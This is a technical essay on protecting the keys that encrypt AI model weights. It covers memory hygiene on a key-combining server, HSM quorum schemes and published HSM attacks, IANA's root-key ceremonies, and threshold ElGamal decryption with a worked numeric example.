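**A dedicated, stateless machine.** The combiner should have its own physical server that starts from a read-only image, has no swap, keeps nothing on disk and restarts after every session. This removes the risks from snapshots, other tenants and the administrators of a virtual host. It also keeps out attacks that require running code on the same machine, such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich showed in September 2025 that a new variant works on DDR5. It worked on the 15 modules they tested, and they described how to use it to steal a private key from memory. Malware that enters during one session is gone after the restart, unless it has altered the image or the firmware. Some developers also keep the machine offline, which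 works better for restoring backups than for servers that restart at night.

**Locked and dump-excluded memory.** A Linux program can call mlock to keep a region of memory from being swapped to disk. One setting leaves the region out of the process's crash dumps, and another turns off those dumps altogether and prevents other programs under the same user account from attaching a debugger. The program has to apply these protections before the first share arrives, and they have to cover the network buffers as well as the key. Locking doesn't keep memory out of a hibernation file or a virtual machine snapshot, and neither dump setting applies to a dump of the whole kernel.

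The Linux call memfd_secret gives a program memory that the kernel removes from its direct map. Because the direct map normally covers all physical memory, a bug that lets an attacker read kernel addresses can expose every program's data. Rapoport (2021), who developed the feature, wrote that it was meant for environments where a hostile tenant tries to trick the kernel into handing over another tenant's memory.

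Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)* (2026) explains that, to read this memory, an attacker inside the kernel would have to build new page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory, or start a privileged process that takes over the program. Linux also cannot hibernate while any program is using such memory. The feature was off by default when Rapoport introduced it, so an operator should confirm that the running kernel has it enabled.

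The memfd_secret system call gives weak protection against someone who already controls the machine. In a comment under LWN's *memfd_secret() in 5.14* (2021), the kernel developer David Hildenbrand pointed out that it doesn't protect against kernel exploits, or against root in most set-ups. Code that runs inside the kernel may be able to map the hidden pages again. With memfd_secret, a bug that only lets an attacker read memory is no longer enough to get the key from those pages. But the AES code must also move the key through registers and the stack, which are outside the hidden region.

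**Wiping that the compiler can't remove.** Compilers delete writes whose result the program never uses, so they may remove a line that fills a buffer with zeros just before the program releases it. Functions such as explicit_bzero on Linux and memset_explicit in the 2023 C standard prevent this, but they erase only the bytes the programmer names and miss copies in registers or on the stack. Linux can also clear every page of memory that a program gives back, if it is booted with the option init_on_free=1. This erases copies in memory that the program missed, but only when the pages are released. Halderman and colleagues recovered parts of expanded keys even after another program had partly overwritten them, which is a good reason to wipe keys immediately.

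If a combiner answers network requests, the code that parses them should run in a different process from the code that holds the key, because an over-read like Heartbleed returns only the memory of the process that has the bug. The separation doesn't help if the network process decrypts the incoming messages, since it then handles every share in readable form. To prevent this, the custodians can encrypt their shares to a public key whose private half exists only in the combining process. The network process then passes on only ciphertext, which is useless to an attacker who reads all of its memory.

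Programming languages and libraries now provide some of these protections. In C, the cryptography library libsodium can allocate memory that it locks, surrounds with inaccessible pages and wipes on release. Rust's zeroize package wipes a value when the program is finished with it, although moving the value can leave the old bytes behind. Go 1.26 added an experimental package, runtime/secret, which runs a function and then erases the registers and stack it used. It erases the function's heap memory later, when the garbage collector finds that nothing refers to it. Java programs can keep secrets in memory outside the garbage collector's control, but the standard cryptography classes copy keys back into ordinary memory. For a combiner, which only handles a few short secrets, a small program in C or Rust is easier to check than one in Java.

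### An attacker who controls the kernel

These measures work against a thief who breaks in after the custodians have finished. Suppose the custodians rebuild the key twice a year, and each time stray copies stay in memory for 90 days, until the next restart. The key is readable for 180 days a year, and a thief who breaks in for one hour on a random day has about a 49% chance of finding it. If the program leaves no copies, the break-in has to coincide with a reassembly, and the chance falls to about 0.02%.

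A thief who can stay on the machine until the next reassembly gets the key. The kernel schedules the combining program, maps its memory and delivers its network data, so whoever controls the kernel can stop the program just after it adds the shares together and read the key from the registers. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the processor decrypts whatever the kernel reads.

Stopping such an attacker takes an HSM, an enclave or threshold decryption.

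### Searching for a dummy key

A developer can find out what a combiner leaves in memory by giving it a test key and then searching for that key. 3mdeb tested ram-wipe, a tool that overwrites memory when a Linux machine shuts down, this way. The company set up a virtual machine whose disk was encrypted with two 256-bit AES keys, restarted it in different ways, saved its memory and searched it with a key-finding program called aeskeyfind.

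After clean restarts with the wipe, the program found no keys, although about 255 MB in the upper part of memory still held other data. After a forced reset, it found both keys every time, because the wipe never ran. The virtual machine's memory doesn't fade during a reset, so this was the worst case for the defender. 3mdeb's runs didn't include a clean restart without the wipe, so it's unclear how much the tool contributed to the absence of keys after clean restarts.

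For a combiner, the test could go as follows.

1. Generate a random dummy key, split it three-of-five and use it to wrap a dummy data key. A well-known test key from a standards document is a bad choice, because cryptography libraries may contain it for their self-tests.
2. Run the combiner as in production, but stop it right after the reassembly and save the whole memory. The search must find the dummy key here. If it doesn't, the search is faulty, and a clean result later means nothing.
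3. Let the program finish. Save memory again after a second, after the program has exited and after an hour of normal work.
4. Repeat the reassembly and crash the program while it holds the key, then crash the kernel. Search the dump files and any server to which the machine uploads them.
5. Repeat it with memory nearly full, so that Linux starts to swap, and search the raw swap area. Do the same with hibernation if the machine allows it.
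6. Find every snapshot and backup made during the test, including those from scheduled jobs, and search them too.

The search should run on another machine, because a search program on the combiner has the dummy key in its own memory and will find that copy. If the combiner is a virtual machine, the host can save its memory from outside. On a physical server, a restart may destroy the evidence. Princeton CITP, which published a do-it-yourself test by the 2008 researchers, warns that finding no key can mean only that the firmware cleared the memory. A test build on a virtual machine is a reasonable substitute, as long as the developer also checks the real server's disks and dump settings.

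The list of things to search for is longer than the 32 bytes of the key. It should include:

- the key in reverse byte order, as many arithmetic libraries store large integers
- its expanded AES form
- the data key and its expanded form
- each share used, as bytes and as the text in which the custodian sent it

Halderman and colleagues' search program looks for the round keys in their standard order, but some AES code stores them differently for decryption. The stopped run in step 2 shows whether the program can find them in the combiner's layout. Searching for eight-byte pieces of the key is also worthwhile, because it can find a partly overwritten copy. A random eight-byte piece has about a 1 in 270 million chance of appearing by accident in 64 GB of memory, so nearly any match is real.

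| Where the dummy key or a share appears | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| the program's memory after it has finished | the compiler removed the wipe, or a buffer has no wipe | use a wipe the compiler keeps, and wipe after each conversion |
| free memory after the program has exited | Linux released the pages without clearing them | wipe before exit and turn on init_on_free |
| swap area | the program locked its memory too late or not at all | lock before the first share arrives, and remove swap |
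| the program's crash dump | the dump settings don't cover that buffer | turn off dumps for the whole process |
| kernel crash dump | process settings don't apply to it | turn off kernel dumps on this machine |
| snapshot or backup | a scheduled job saved the virtual machine's memory | exclude the machine from the job, or use a physical server |
| log file or command history | someone typed a share into a command, or debug logging was on | read shares from a hidden prompt, and turn debug logging off |

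The bytes around a match usually show which buffer it is in. Readable text next to a share suggests that the message parser left the copy, and 208 bytes of matching round keys after the key point to the AES code. The developer has to repeat the whole test after each change, since even a new compiler version can bring back a removed copy. If a real key has already passed through a version that fails the test, the developer should treat that key as exposed.

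The stopped run in step 2 will find the key even if the developer fixes everything else. It does what an attacker who controls the kernel or the virtual host would do, and on an ordinary server nothing in the table keeps it from finding the key.

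## Reassembling the key inside a hardware security module

The custodians can instead bring their shares to an HSM, which combines them inside its casing. A thief who controls the kernel of the attached computer (the host) can't read the HSM's memory, so stray copies, swap files and crash dumps on the host no longer expose the wrapping key. The thief can still send requests to the HSM while it is open for use, and the HSM still has to output the data key.

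HSM vendors use "quorum" or "M of N" for two different arrangements. In one, smartcards hold shares and the module rebuilds a secret from them. In the other, the whole key is already inside the module, which won't use it until enough people approve.

### Shares on cards, or approvals

Entrust's nShield modules, which use shares, keep their application keys as encrypted files outside the module. According to a white paper by nCipher, the earlier name behind the nShield line, only the module can decrypt these files, once the operator's conditions are met. The operator can require an Operator Card Set, such as five smartcards of which any three must be present. Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards* explains that only modules in the same "Security World", a group that shares its master keys, can read the cards. With a standard set, the module removes the keys from its memory when someone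 pulls the last required card out of the reader.

The host may relay traffic between a card and the module, so an attacker could steal shares there. According to Entrust's *Security Worlds*, the company's remote-administration cards avoid this by setting up an encrypted channel with the module before sending any share.

Amazon's CloudHSM, a service that rents out dedicated HSMs, lets a customer require a quorum of approvals for operations with a particular key. AWS lists signing, wrapping and unwrapping among these operations. The requester first gets a token from the module. Each approver signs the token with a private key, and the module checks the signatures against public keys that the approvers registered earlier with AWS's *registerQuorumPubKey* command, which requires 2048-bit RSA keys. For administrators, lowering the required number of approvals takes at least the current number,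 so no administrator can switch the rule off alone. AWS also recommends having at least two more officers than the required number of approvals, which means at least five officers if three approvals are required.

The difference matters when a thief gets hold of the module.

| What the thief has | Cards hold shares (nShield) | Module counts approvals (CloudHSM) |
|---|---|---|
| the module, with its protections intact | nothing | nothing |
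| the module, and a way past its protections | the module's own keys, but not a wrapping key that needs the absent cards | the wrapping key |
| k cards with PINs, or k approvers' private keys | shares that no outside module can read | valid approvals, but no module to send them to |
| both, with the protections intact | use of the wrapping key for as long as the thief keeps the module | the same |

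In the last row, the thief can unwrap any data key if they have its wrapped copy. For a model developer, this is as bad as losing the wrapping key itself. In the nShield column, the thief also needs the encrypted key file, but that file is usually on the host's disk.

The second row shows why splitting the key helps. If the module stores the whole key, the quorum is a check in its software, and an attacker who can change the software can skip it. If the module must rebuild the key from three cards kept elsewhere, changing the software doesn't give the attacker the key until three custodians next bring their cards. The altered module can then keep a copy, as a compromised server would.

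Approvals have the advantage that they can cover a single operation. Once a card quorum opens the key, whoever controls the host can request as many unwraps as the module can process. Entrust also sells persistent card sets, whose keys stay loaded after the card is removed. These would let a server restart overnight without the custodians, but they would also let an intruder on the host use the key all night.

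Thales's Luna modules are harder to classify. According to Thales's *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, a module generates a secret for each role when an operator initialises it, and writes the secret onto small physical tokens called PED keys. The operator can split a secret over several PED keys. The rebuilt secret identifies the role, while the application keys are already in the module. A thief who breaks the casing gets only ciphertext if the module also uses that secret to encrypt its stored keys, but gets the keys themselves if the module merely compares the secret with a stored value. A developer should ask the vendor which method the module uses.

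Either arrangement can leave a second way to reach the key. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* notes that backing up or restoring keys takes two kinds of PED key, a black one for the Crypto Officer and a red one for the "domain", the group of modules that may exchange keys. If a developer splits the black key's secret among five people but leaves the red key's secret whole, the backups are weaker than if both were split. On an nShield, administrator cards can authorise the replacement of a lost set of operator cards if the developer has enabled that feature, so the administrators' quorum should be at least as large as the operators'.

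### A session from start to finish

Suppose the developer chooses cards, requires three of the five, and uses the wrapping key to release data keys. The first four steps happen once.

1. **Initialise the module.** Staff install firmware that they have checked against the vendor's published hash, and the module generates the wrapping key from its own random numbers. The module takes the place of Shamir's dealer, so no person or server has the key even at the start.
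2. **Issue the cards and PINs.** The module writes one share to each card and each custodian types a PIN unobserved. CCAT's *Lessons learned* (2026), notes by a University of Cologne team on its own ceremony that April, reports a change to the rule of reading everything aloud for the witness. Phones and smartwatches in the room could pick up a spoken PIN, so the team now speaks only non-secret values such as serial numbers. Its devices also allow just three wrong attempts at the user PIN, which means that a nervous custodian can lock a card during the ceremony.
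3. **Test every card.** Opening the module with cards 1, 2 and 3 and then with 3, 4 and 5 covers all five. A card that fails now is an inconvenience. If the developer finds out two years later, after another custodian has lost a card, there may be no spare left.
4. **Seal the equipment.** The module, the cards and the card reader go into tamper-evident bags, and the witness records each bag's number.

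The remaining steps recur whenever the custodians release a data key.

5. **Start the record, then open the bags.** In NSRC's *ABC DNSSEC Key Ceremony Scripts* (2014), a training script, the administrator begins capturing the terminal's output before connecting the card reader. The administrator also reads out each bag number so that everyone present can compare it with the previous script.
6. **Insert the quorum.** Three custodians put in their cards one at a time and enter their PINs. The module rebuilds the secret.
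7. **Check the request.** The custodians compare two fingerprints with values they received separately: one of the wrapped data key, and one of the public key of the server that is to receive it.
8. **Unwrap the data key.** The module decrypts it and encrypts it again for that server.
9. **Close.** A custodian removes the last card, and the administrator asks for one more unwrap, which must fail. Someone who skips this test may not notice that the card set is persistent.
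10. **Finish the record.** The administrator exports the module's log, and the witness checks that the number of unwraps in it equals the number the custodians approved. An extra entry is the clearest sign that the host made a request of its own.

Things will go wrong during a session, so the people in the room need a rule for handling problems. Under a ceremony script from Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that runs internet infrastructure, any participant who notices a problem interrupts at once. Everyone agrees on a solution before continuing, and a witness records significant deviations on an exception sheet.

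### How the data key leaves the module

If the module returns the data key in plaintext, a thief on the host can read it, and the key faces the same risks as on an ordinary server. Step 8 avoids this by encrypting the data key to the loading server, so the host passes on only ciphertext.

Most HSMs have a standard programming interface, PKCS #11, in which each key has a list of permitted uses. "Decrypt" means that the module decrypts data and returns the result to the caller. "Unwrap" means that the module decrypts a key and keeps the result inside as a new key. The data key stays inside the module only if the wrapping key permits unwrapping but not decryption. If it also permits decryption, a program can submit the wrapped data key as ordinary data and get the 32-byte key back unencrypted.

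Once the data key is inside, the developer wants the module to wrap it only for the loading server. If the settings are too loose, an attacker can extract the data key with two requests. The attacker first asks the module to wrap the data key under another key the attacker can use, then asks it to decrypt the result with that same key, as if it were ordinary data. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), by the security team at the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, lists this "wrap and decrypt" attack among the weaknesses in the standard's design. To prevent it, the developer should give no key both the wrap and the decrypt permission.

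An attacker could also skip the second request by wrapping the data key under their own public key and decrypting it elsewhere. To guard against this, PKCS #11 has a setting that makes the module wrap a key only under keys an administrator has marked as trusted. The developer then marks the loading servers' public keys as trusted in a separate session. If a quorum approves "one unwrap" without also specifying the recipient, the host's software chooses the recipient.

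If every weight matrix has its own data key, loading the model once can require unwrapping hundreds of keys. A module can do this within one session, but the custodians can't compare hundreds of fingerprints by eye. They would have to check one fingerprint of the whole file header instead.

### Why the module doesn't decrypt the weights

Keeping the data key inside the module and decrypting the weight file there seems safer, but speed is an obstacle. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, an ordinary server decrypts about 5.7 gigabytes per second. HSMs mostly handle small jobs such as signatures and key unwrapping, and a networked module can't decrypt the file faster than its connection delivers it.

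The table gives the time for one two-terabyte file at three assumed rates. The second and third rates are the most that a 1-gigabit and a 10-gigabit network port can carry, so a module behind such a port cannot exceed them.

| Rate | Time for 2 TB | Modules needed to match one server |
|---|---|---|
| 300 megabits per second | 15 hours | about 150 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 46 |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 5 |

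At a gigabit per second, loading the model onto a hundred servers one after another would take 18 days. The developer could have the module decrypt the file once for all of them, but then someone has to send the weights to the other ninety-nine servers, either unencrypted or encrypted under a new data key.

Decrypting the weights inside the module would force a thief to get the weights themselves, not just a key, past any cap on outbound traffic. But the module would return every decrypted byte to the loading server, because the accelerators need it, so a thief on that server would still get the same weights. For most developers that is a small gain for a very slow load, so they unwrap only the data key in the module.

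### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The best-documented quorum around an HSM protects a signing key. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and its DNSSEC extension signs the answers so that a forger can't alter them undetected. The chain of signatures starts at the root zone, whose most important key is the key-signing key. IANA, which is run by an affiliate of the internet body ICANN, is responsible for that key.

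IANA uses the key about four times a year. At each ceremony, staff and outside volunteers use an HSM to sign the working keys that the company Verisign will use to sign the root zone for the next quarter. The first ceremony listed in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* was in June 2010. The HSMs are in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

The arrangement has two quorums, set out in IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

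| | Crypto Officers | Recovery Key Share Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| What their credentials do | activate a module that already holds the signing key | rebuild the key that encrypts the backups |
| Where the credentials are | in safe deposit boxes inside a safe at the site | in sealed bags in different places, under each holder's control |
| When IANA needs them | at every ceremony | when it has to restore a module |

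The officers' cards hold parts of the data that activates the signing key, not shares of the key itself, which is stored in encrypted form in the module. Members of the recovery group do hold shares of a key. Both groups come from the wider internet community, and their members may not work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. This addresses the weakness of having custodians who share an employer and a login system.

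The officers also can't reach their own cards without help. Each has a metal key to a safe deposit box, but the box is in a safe inside a guarded room. Entering the room takes a ceremony administrator and an internal witness. Opening the safes takes two more staff, one from each of two pairs of safe controllers. With the three officers, that makes seven people in four roles.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard and publishes it, so the PINs add no protection. IANA relies instead on the boxes, the safes and the people, and avoids the risk that an officer forgets a PIN. A published PIN would not suit a developer whose custodians keep their cards at home. The policy also requires enough officers to stay present for as long as the module is active, which rules out leaving it active overnight.

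IANA estimates that if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group large enough to get past the controls is less than one in a million. This can be checked roughly. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, or 1 in 270. A conspiracy also needs one safe controller from each of two pairs, and the chance that a pair includes a dishonest one is 9.75%, so the combined chance is about 36 in a million. It also needs an administrator and a witness, so the final figure depends on how many of each IANA can choose from. With three of each, the chance is 0.7 in a million, and with four of each it is 1.2 in a million. The estimate therefore holds only for small pools. It also assumes that dishonesty is independent, so that nobody recruits or threatens several people at once. Most of the protection comes from requiring people in different roles,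 since the officers' quorum alone would leave a chance of 1 in 270.

#### Scripts and recordings

Anyone can check what happens in the room, because IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live and publishes the draft script in advance, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025). For the August 2026 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the script with handwritten notes, footage from three cameras, the signing log, a certificate for the destruction of two old modules, and the image of the signing computer's operating system with its hash. IANA must review its audit logs after each ceremony, keep them on site for at least a year and archive them for at least ten more.

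Even with this preparation, deviations are normal. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, called the April 2025 ceremony his first in two years with no exceptions to the script. A developer planning to use human custodians should expect small errors in most sessions.

#### What has gone wrong

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo found during maintenance that a lock on one of the safes had failed. The safes held critical material for the ceremonies, including the HSMs, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A locksmith had to drill out the lock, The Register (2020) reported. IANA's head, Kim Davies, wrote in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the work began on a Friday morning and the safe was open by Saturday. The ceremony took place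 four days late. No key was at risk, and the schedule had enough slack to absorb the delay. If a developer's model were offline until the custodians met, the same delay would keep it offline for four more days.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that ICANN's board had published a contingency plan warning of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet. IANA moved the April ceremony from Virginia to California, where its staff are based. Four of the outside representatives sent their safe deposit keys to the staff, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

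The quorum was formally complete, but that day all the keys were held by employees of the organisation that the outsiders are supposed to check. The only remaining safeguards were the broadcast, the script and the number of staff who would have had to collude. The decision was probably right, given the alternative. But a quorum's strength depends on its emergency procedure, so a developer should write that procedure before an emergency.

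IANA also used the April 2020 ceremony to sign for three quarters at once, and did the same in February 2021. Its rules let it hold back the later signatures until they are needed. A developer could similarly release data keys for several future loads in one session, but that is riskier because a stolen data key opens its file for as long as a copy exists, whereas a stolen signature is valid for at most 21 days.

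In April 2023, IANA learned that the manufacturer of its Keyper PLUS modules would stop making them (ICANN, *Hardware Security Module Replacement*, 2024). IANA generated a new root key that month but later retired it because the key would have outlived support for the modules (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, 2026). IANA chose a Luna module from Thales and generated another key in April 2024.

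The root zone switched to that key on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after the manufacturer's decision. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the registry for Japan's .jp domain, adds that ICANN had reports of some affected systems and was assessing them. IANA will revoke the old key in January 2027.

Most of that time was spent waiting for the world's DNS servers to pick up the new key. A model developer doesn't have to wait for outside servers and can change modules in one session. The old module unwraps each data key and encrypts it to the new module's public key. This requires a working old module and a complete quorum that day, so the developer should make the move while spare parts for the old module still exist.

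### Published attacks on HSMs

An HSM is a small computer with its own operating system, and its software has bugs. Independent researchers seldom test these devices because they are expensive and usually locked away. Two attacks are publicly documented in some detail, and they differ in the access the attacker needed.

#### From the host into the module

Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger examined a module, a card inside an ordinary Linux server, from a major vendor they did not name. They assumed an attacker who had taken over the server and could communicate with the module but had no credentials for it, which is the kind of attacker an HSM should stop.

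Inside the module, the researchers found a Linux kernel from 2009. The main process, which handled all messages from outside, ran with full privileges. The module let customers install their own programs, so the researchers installed a debugger. They then took the usage examples from the vendor's documentation, changed bytes at random and sent the results to functions that needed no login. This revealed about 14 memory-corruption bugs. One resembled Heartbleed and let a logged-in attacker read parts of the module's memory.

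Another bug, in the code that reads a saved hash computation, let them run their own code without logging in. They used it to alter the login check so that it accepted an administrator without valid credentials, which let them install a malicious program with the vendor's own tools. The module encrypted all its stored secrets under a single key kept in one of its components. Their code read that key and copied the flash memory, and they decrypted every secret on another computer.

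They also found a flaw in how the module checked signatures on firmware updates. The flaw let them install a backdoor that survived later updates and made the module's random numbers predictable, so an attacker could guess any key the module generated afterwards.

The vendor published a firmware update that fixed the vulnerabilities, but a backdoor an attacker has already installed survives the update. The owner of a compromised module has to replace it and every key it ever held.

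Approvals would not have stopped this attack, because the module stored complete keys and the researchers rewrote the login check. If the wrapping key had depended on three cards kept by the custodians, a copy of the flash memory would not have been enough to recover the keys, but the backdoor could still have captured them at the next session. Starting the host from a clean, read-only image before each session and keeping it off the network, as IANA does with its signing computer, makes it much harder for an attacker to get onto the host.

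#### Through the casing of an nShield

In 2025, penetration testers found a way into the nShield Connect XC, a network appliance that contains an nShield HSM card and a small server. A chassis management board in the server controls the hardware. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693*, an entry in a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker with physical access could get past the tamper label, open the case without leaving evidence and connect to a debugging port on that board. The flaw also affected the nShield 5c and nShield HSMi. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59694*, an attacker could use such access to permanently change the board's firmware and influence how the appliance starts.

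In *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025), Entrust says that the testers used a USB port on the front panel to reach the server in the appliance, but did not reach the HSM card or its keys. Entrust also says that nobody can exploit the flaw remotely and that it knows of no customer who suffered an attack. Software versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 include the fix, and new units ship with it.

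According to a related entry, ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2025-59695*, a user with root access to the appliance's operating system can rewrite the chassis board's firmware without any further login. An attacker who found some other way to become root could do that step without touching the device. The published records don't include such a way, so Entrust's claim stands for now.

With a split key, the attack gives the intruder the same access as a compromised host. The intruder can't read shares from remote-administration cards, because the encrypted channel ends in the HSM card. But an altered appliance could go unnoticed until the next session, then send its own unwrap requests while the custodians' cards are in place. The intruder would get all the data keys if the module returns them in plaintext, but only ciphertext it can't decrypt if the module always encrypts them under public keys that an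 administrator has marked as trusted.

The testers also opened the case without leaving the signs of tampering that custodians look for in step 5. An intact seal is therefore weak evidence that nobody has opened the module. A safe that takes several people to open, with a log of every opening, gives better evidence. It also keeps an attacker from getting the time alone with the appliance that Entrust says the manipulation requires.

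## Threshold decryption, which never reassembles the private key

A key reassembled in an HSM is only as safe as the HSM's casing and software. Custodians can avoid reassembling the wrapping key if it is the private half of a public–private pair. Each custodian then applies its share to the wrapped data key and sends only the result. The machine that needs the data key combines these results to recover it.

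In *Threshold cryptosystems*, presented at a conference in 1989, Desmedt and Frankel (1990) described a practical way to decrypt a message without reassembling the private key. They objected to rebuilding the key because "the one who receives all shares (shadows) may keep the key". They thought this was worse for a public-key system than for an ordinary secret key, because a public key is harder to change. In their scheme, employees send partial results to one designated person, who can read the message but doesn't learn the key.

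### Partial results instead of shares

The scheme uses ElGamal encryption, which works with powers of a public number g. The private key is a number x, and the public key is h = gˣ. To encrypt a message, a program draws a fresh random number r and produces two values:

- u = gʳ
- c = message × hʳ

The factor hʳ, called the mask here, hides the message. It equals uˣ, since both are g raised to the power x × r. Someone who has x can therefore calculate the mask from u and divide c by it.

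A small example uses g = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps, so arithmetic on exponents, including the private key and its shares, is modulo 11. The private key is 7, any two of three custodians can decrypt, and the dealer takes the shares from the polynomial 7 + 3t. The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23.

Suppose the data key is the number 3. The program that wraps it draws r = 4 and computes u = 2⁴ = 16. The mask is 13⁴, which leaves a remainder of 18, and c is 3 × 18 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. The developer stores 16 and 8 next to the encrypted weights.

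| Custodian (t) | Share (7 + 3t, mod 11) | Partial result (16 to the power of the share, mod 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

Custodians 1 and 3 answer the request and return 13 and 6. The recipient works out the same weights as in Shamir's scheme, this time modulo 11. They are 3/(3 − 1) = 7 for custodian 1 and 1/(1 − 3) = 5 for custodian 3. The recipient uses them as exponents:

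13⁷ × 6⁵ = 9 × 2 = 18 (mod 23)

This is the mask, and dividing 8 by 18 gives back the data key, 3.

In effect, the recipient has raised 16 to the power 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11. But no machine computes that sum, because no machine has both shares, 10 and 5. One of the weights is also 7, but this is a coincidence, since the weights depend only on which custodians took part. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, and nobody knows a feasible way to compute x from u and uˣ on an ordinary computer.

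The recipient can also calculate what custodian 2 would have returned, since 13⁶ × 6⁶ leaves a remainder of 3. A thief who captures an ordinary combiner gets every custodian's share, but here the thief gets only the custodians' answers for one wrapped data key. The next data key has a different u, so the old answers are useless for it.

The choice of generator determines whether custodians can combine their results. Computing the weights requires division by differences such as 3 − 1, and division by 2 is impossible modulo an even number. The powers of 5 modulo 23 repeat every 22 steps, so with g = 5 the weights are computed modulo 22, and custodians 1 and 3 could not combine their results. Desmedt and Frankel first solved this by moving to a different number system. They also reported a colleague's simpler suggestion, to use g² instead of g. In this example, g² is 25, which equals 2 modulo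 23. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, and because 11 is prime, the division is possible.

### Creating the key without a dealer

A dealer who creates the private key briefly holds the whole key. Desmedt and Frankel wrote that once everyone has a share, "the center [the dealer] can blow itself up". Shoup and Gennaro note in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (2001) that the custodians can replace the dealer with a protocol they run among themselves.

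In the simplest form of such a protocol, each custodian draws its own random polynomial, for example 2 + 5t, 9 + t and 7 + 8t. Each custodian evaluates its polynomial at every other custodian's number and sends that custodian the result. Custodian 1 keeps 7 from its own polynomial, receives 10 and 4, and adds the three values to get 21. Its share is 10, the remainder modulo 11. The three polynomials add up to 7 + 3t modulo 11, but no custodian computes that sum. To form the public key, the custodians publish 2², 2⁹ and 2⁷ modulo 23, which are 4, 6 and 13. The public key is the product of these modulo 23, which is 13. Real protocols also make each custodian publish commitments to its polynomial, so that the others notice if it sends inconsistent values.

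The custodians can renew their shares in a similar way, using polynomials whose constant term is zero. If the polynomials add up to 4t, the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6. The private key is still 7, so the public key and all the wrapped data keys remain valid.

### The exposure that remains

After setup, the wrapping key is never whole anywhere. The data key still is, because the loading server needs it to decrypt the weights.

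| | Wrapping key rebuilt on an ordinary server | Threshold decryption |
|---|---|---|
| At setup | the dealer has the whole key | the dealer has it, or nobody does if the custodians generate it together |
| What a custodian sends for each load | its share | a partial result for one wrapped data key |
| What the combining machine has | k shares, the wrapping key and the data key | k partial results and the data key |
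| What a thief on that machine can open | every file under the wrapping key | the file being loaded |

Threshold decryption removes the risk of the wrapping key being exposed at the combiner, which was nearly all of the risk in the earlier example. It does not reduce risks that the custodians have in common, such as a shared login system. A developer who adopts it should next work on making the custodians independent of each other.

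Threshold decryption doesn't make the loading server harder to attack, but a thief who breaks in gets less. The expected loss is the same as when the developer splits a separate data key for every file (layout A), but each custodian keeps one share instead of one per file. A thief who stays on the loading server still collects every data key that arrives there.

### Changing the data key

If a data key is stolen, the developer can encrypt the weights again under a new key and delete the old ciphertext, so that the stolen key no longer decrypts the stored weights. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, a server that has just loaded a two-terabyte model could re-encrypt it in about six more minutes, assuming encryption is as fast as decryption. The custodians don't need to take part, because wrapping the new data key requires only the public key.

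Suppose a thief finds a data key in a crash dump and needs 30 days to reach the encrypted file. If the developer changes the key once a year, the chance that the stolen key still works by then is about 92%. The chance falls to 50% if the key changes every 60 days, and to zero if it changes at least every 30 days. The calculation assumes that no copy of the old ciphertext survives, even in a forgotten backup.

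If the loading server re-encrypts the file, it also holds the new data key. A thief on that server at the time has the weights anyway, but stray copies of the new key could leak later. Re-encrypting the file on a separate machine used only for that purpose avoids this, but requires one more request to the custodians for the old data key.

### Partial results that only the recipient can combine

Since u and c are stored openly, anyone who collects k readable partial results can decrypt the data key. In the example, a program that relays 13 and 6 can compute 18, fetch the 8 from storage and recover the data key, 3. Requests often pass through a scheduler or other coordinating program, which would be as attractive a target as a combiner if it relayed readable partial results.

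Desmedt and Frankel mention in passing that the participants could encrypt their messages with a local public-key system. For loading weights, this could work as follows.

1. The loading server generates a one-time key pair. It signs the public half with its own identity key and sends it to each custodian with the wrapped data key.
2. Each custodian checks the signature and decides whether this server may have this file.
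3. The custodian computes its partial result and encrypts it to the one-time public key.
4. The server decrypts the partial results, combines them and erases the one-time private key.

The relaying program handles only ciphertext. Without the signature in step 1, it could substitute its own public key and receive everything.

The developer can also give the recipient a share that no quorum of custodians can replace. *Biometric Verification Secure Against Malicious Adversaries* (2021) uses a two-party version of ElGamal in which one party's partial result is an ordinary ciphertext that only the other party can open. Suppose the developer writes the private key 7 as 3 + 4, gives 3 to the loading server and divides 4 among the custodians. The custodians' results combine to 16⁴, which leaves 9. The server computes 16³, which leaves 2, and multiplies the two to get the mask, 9 × 2 = 18. A thief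 who intercepts every custodian's answer gets only the 9 and still needs the server's share to compute the mask.

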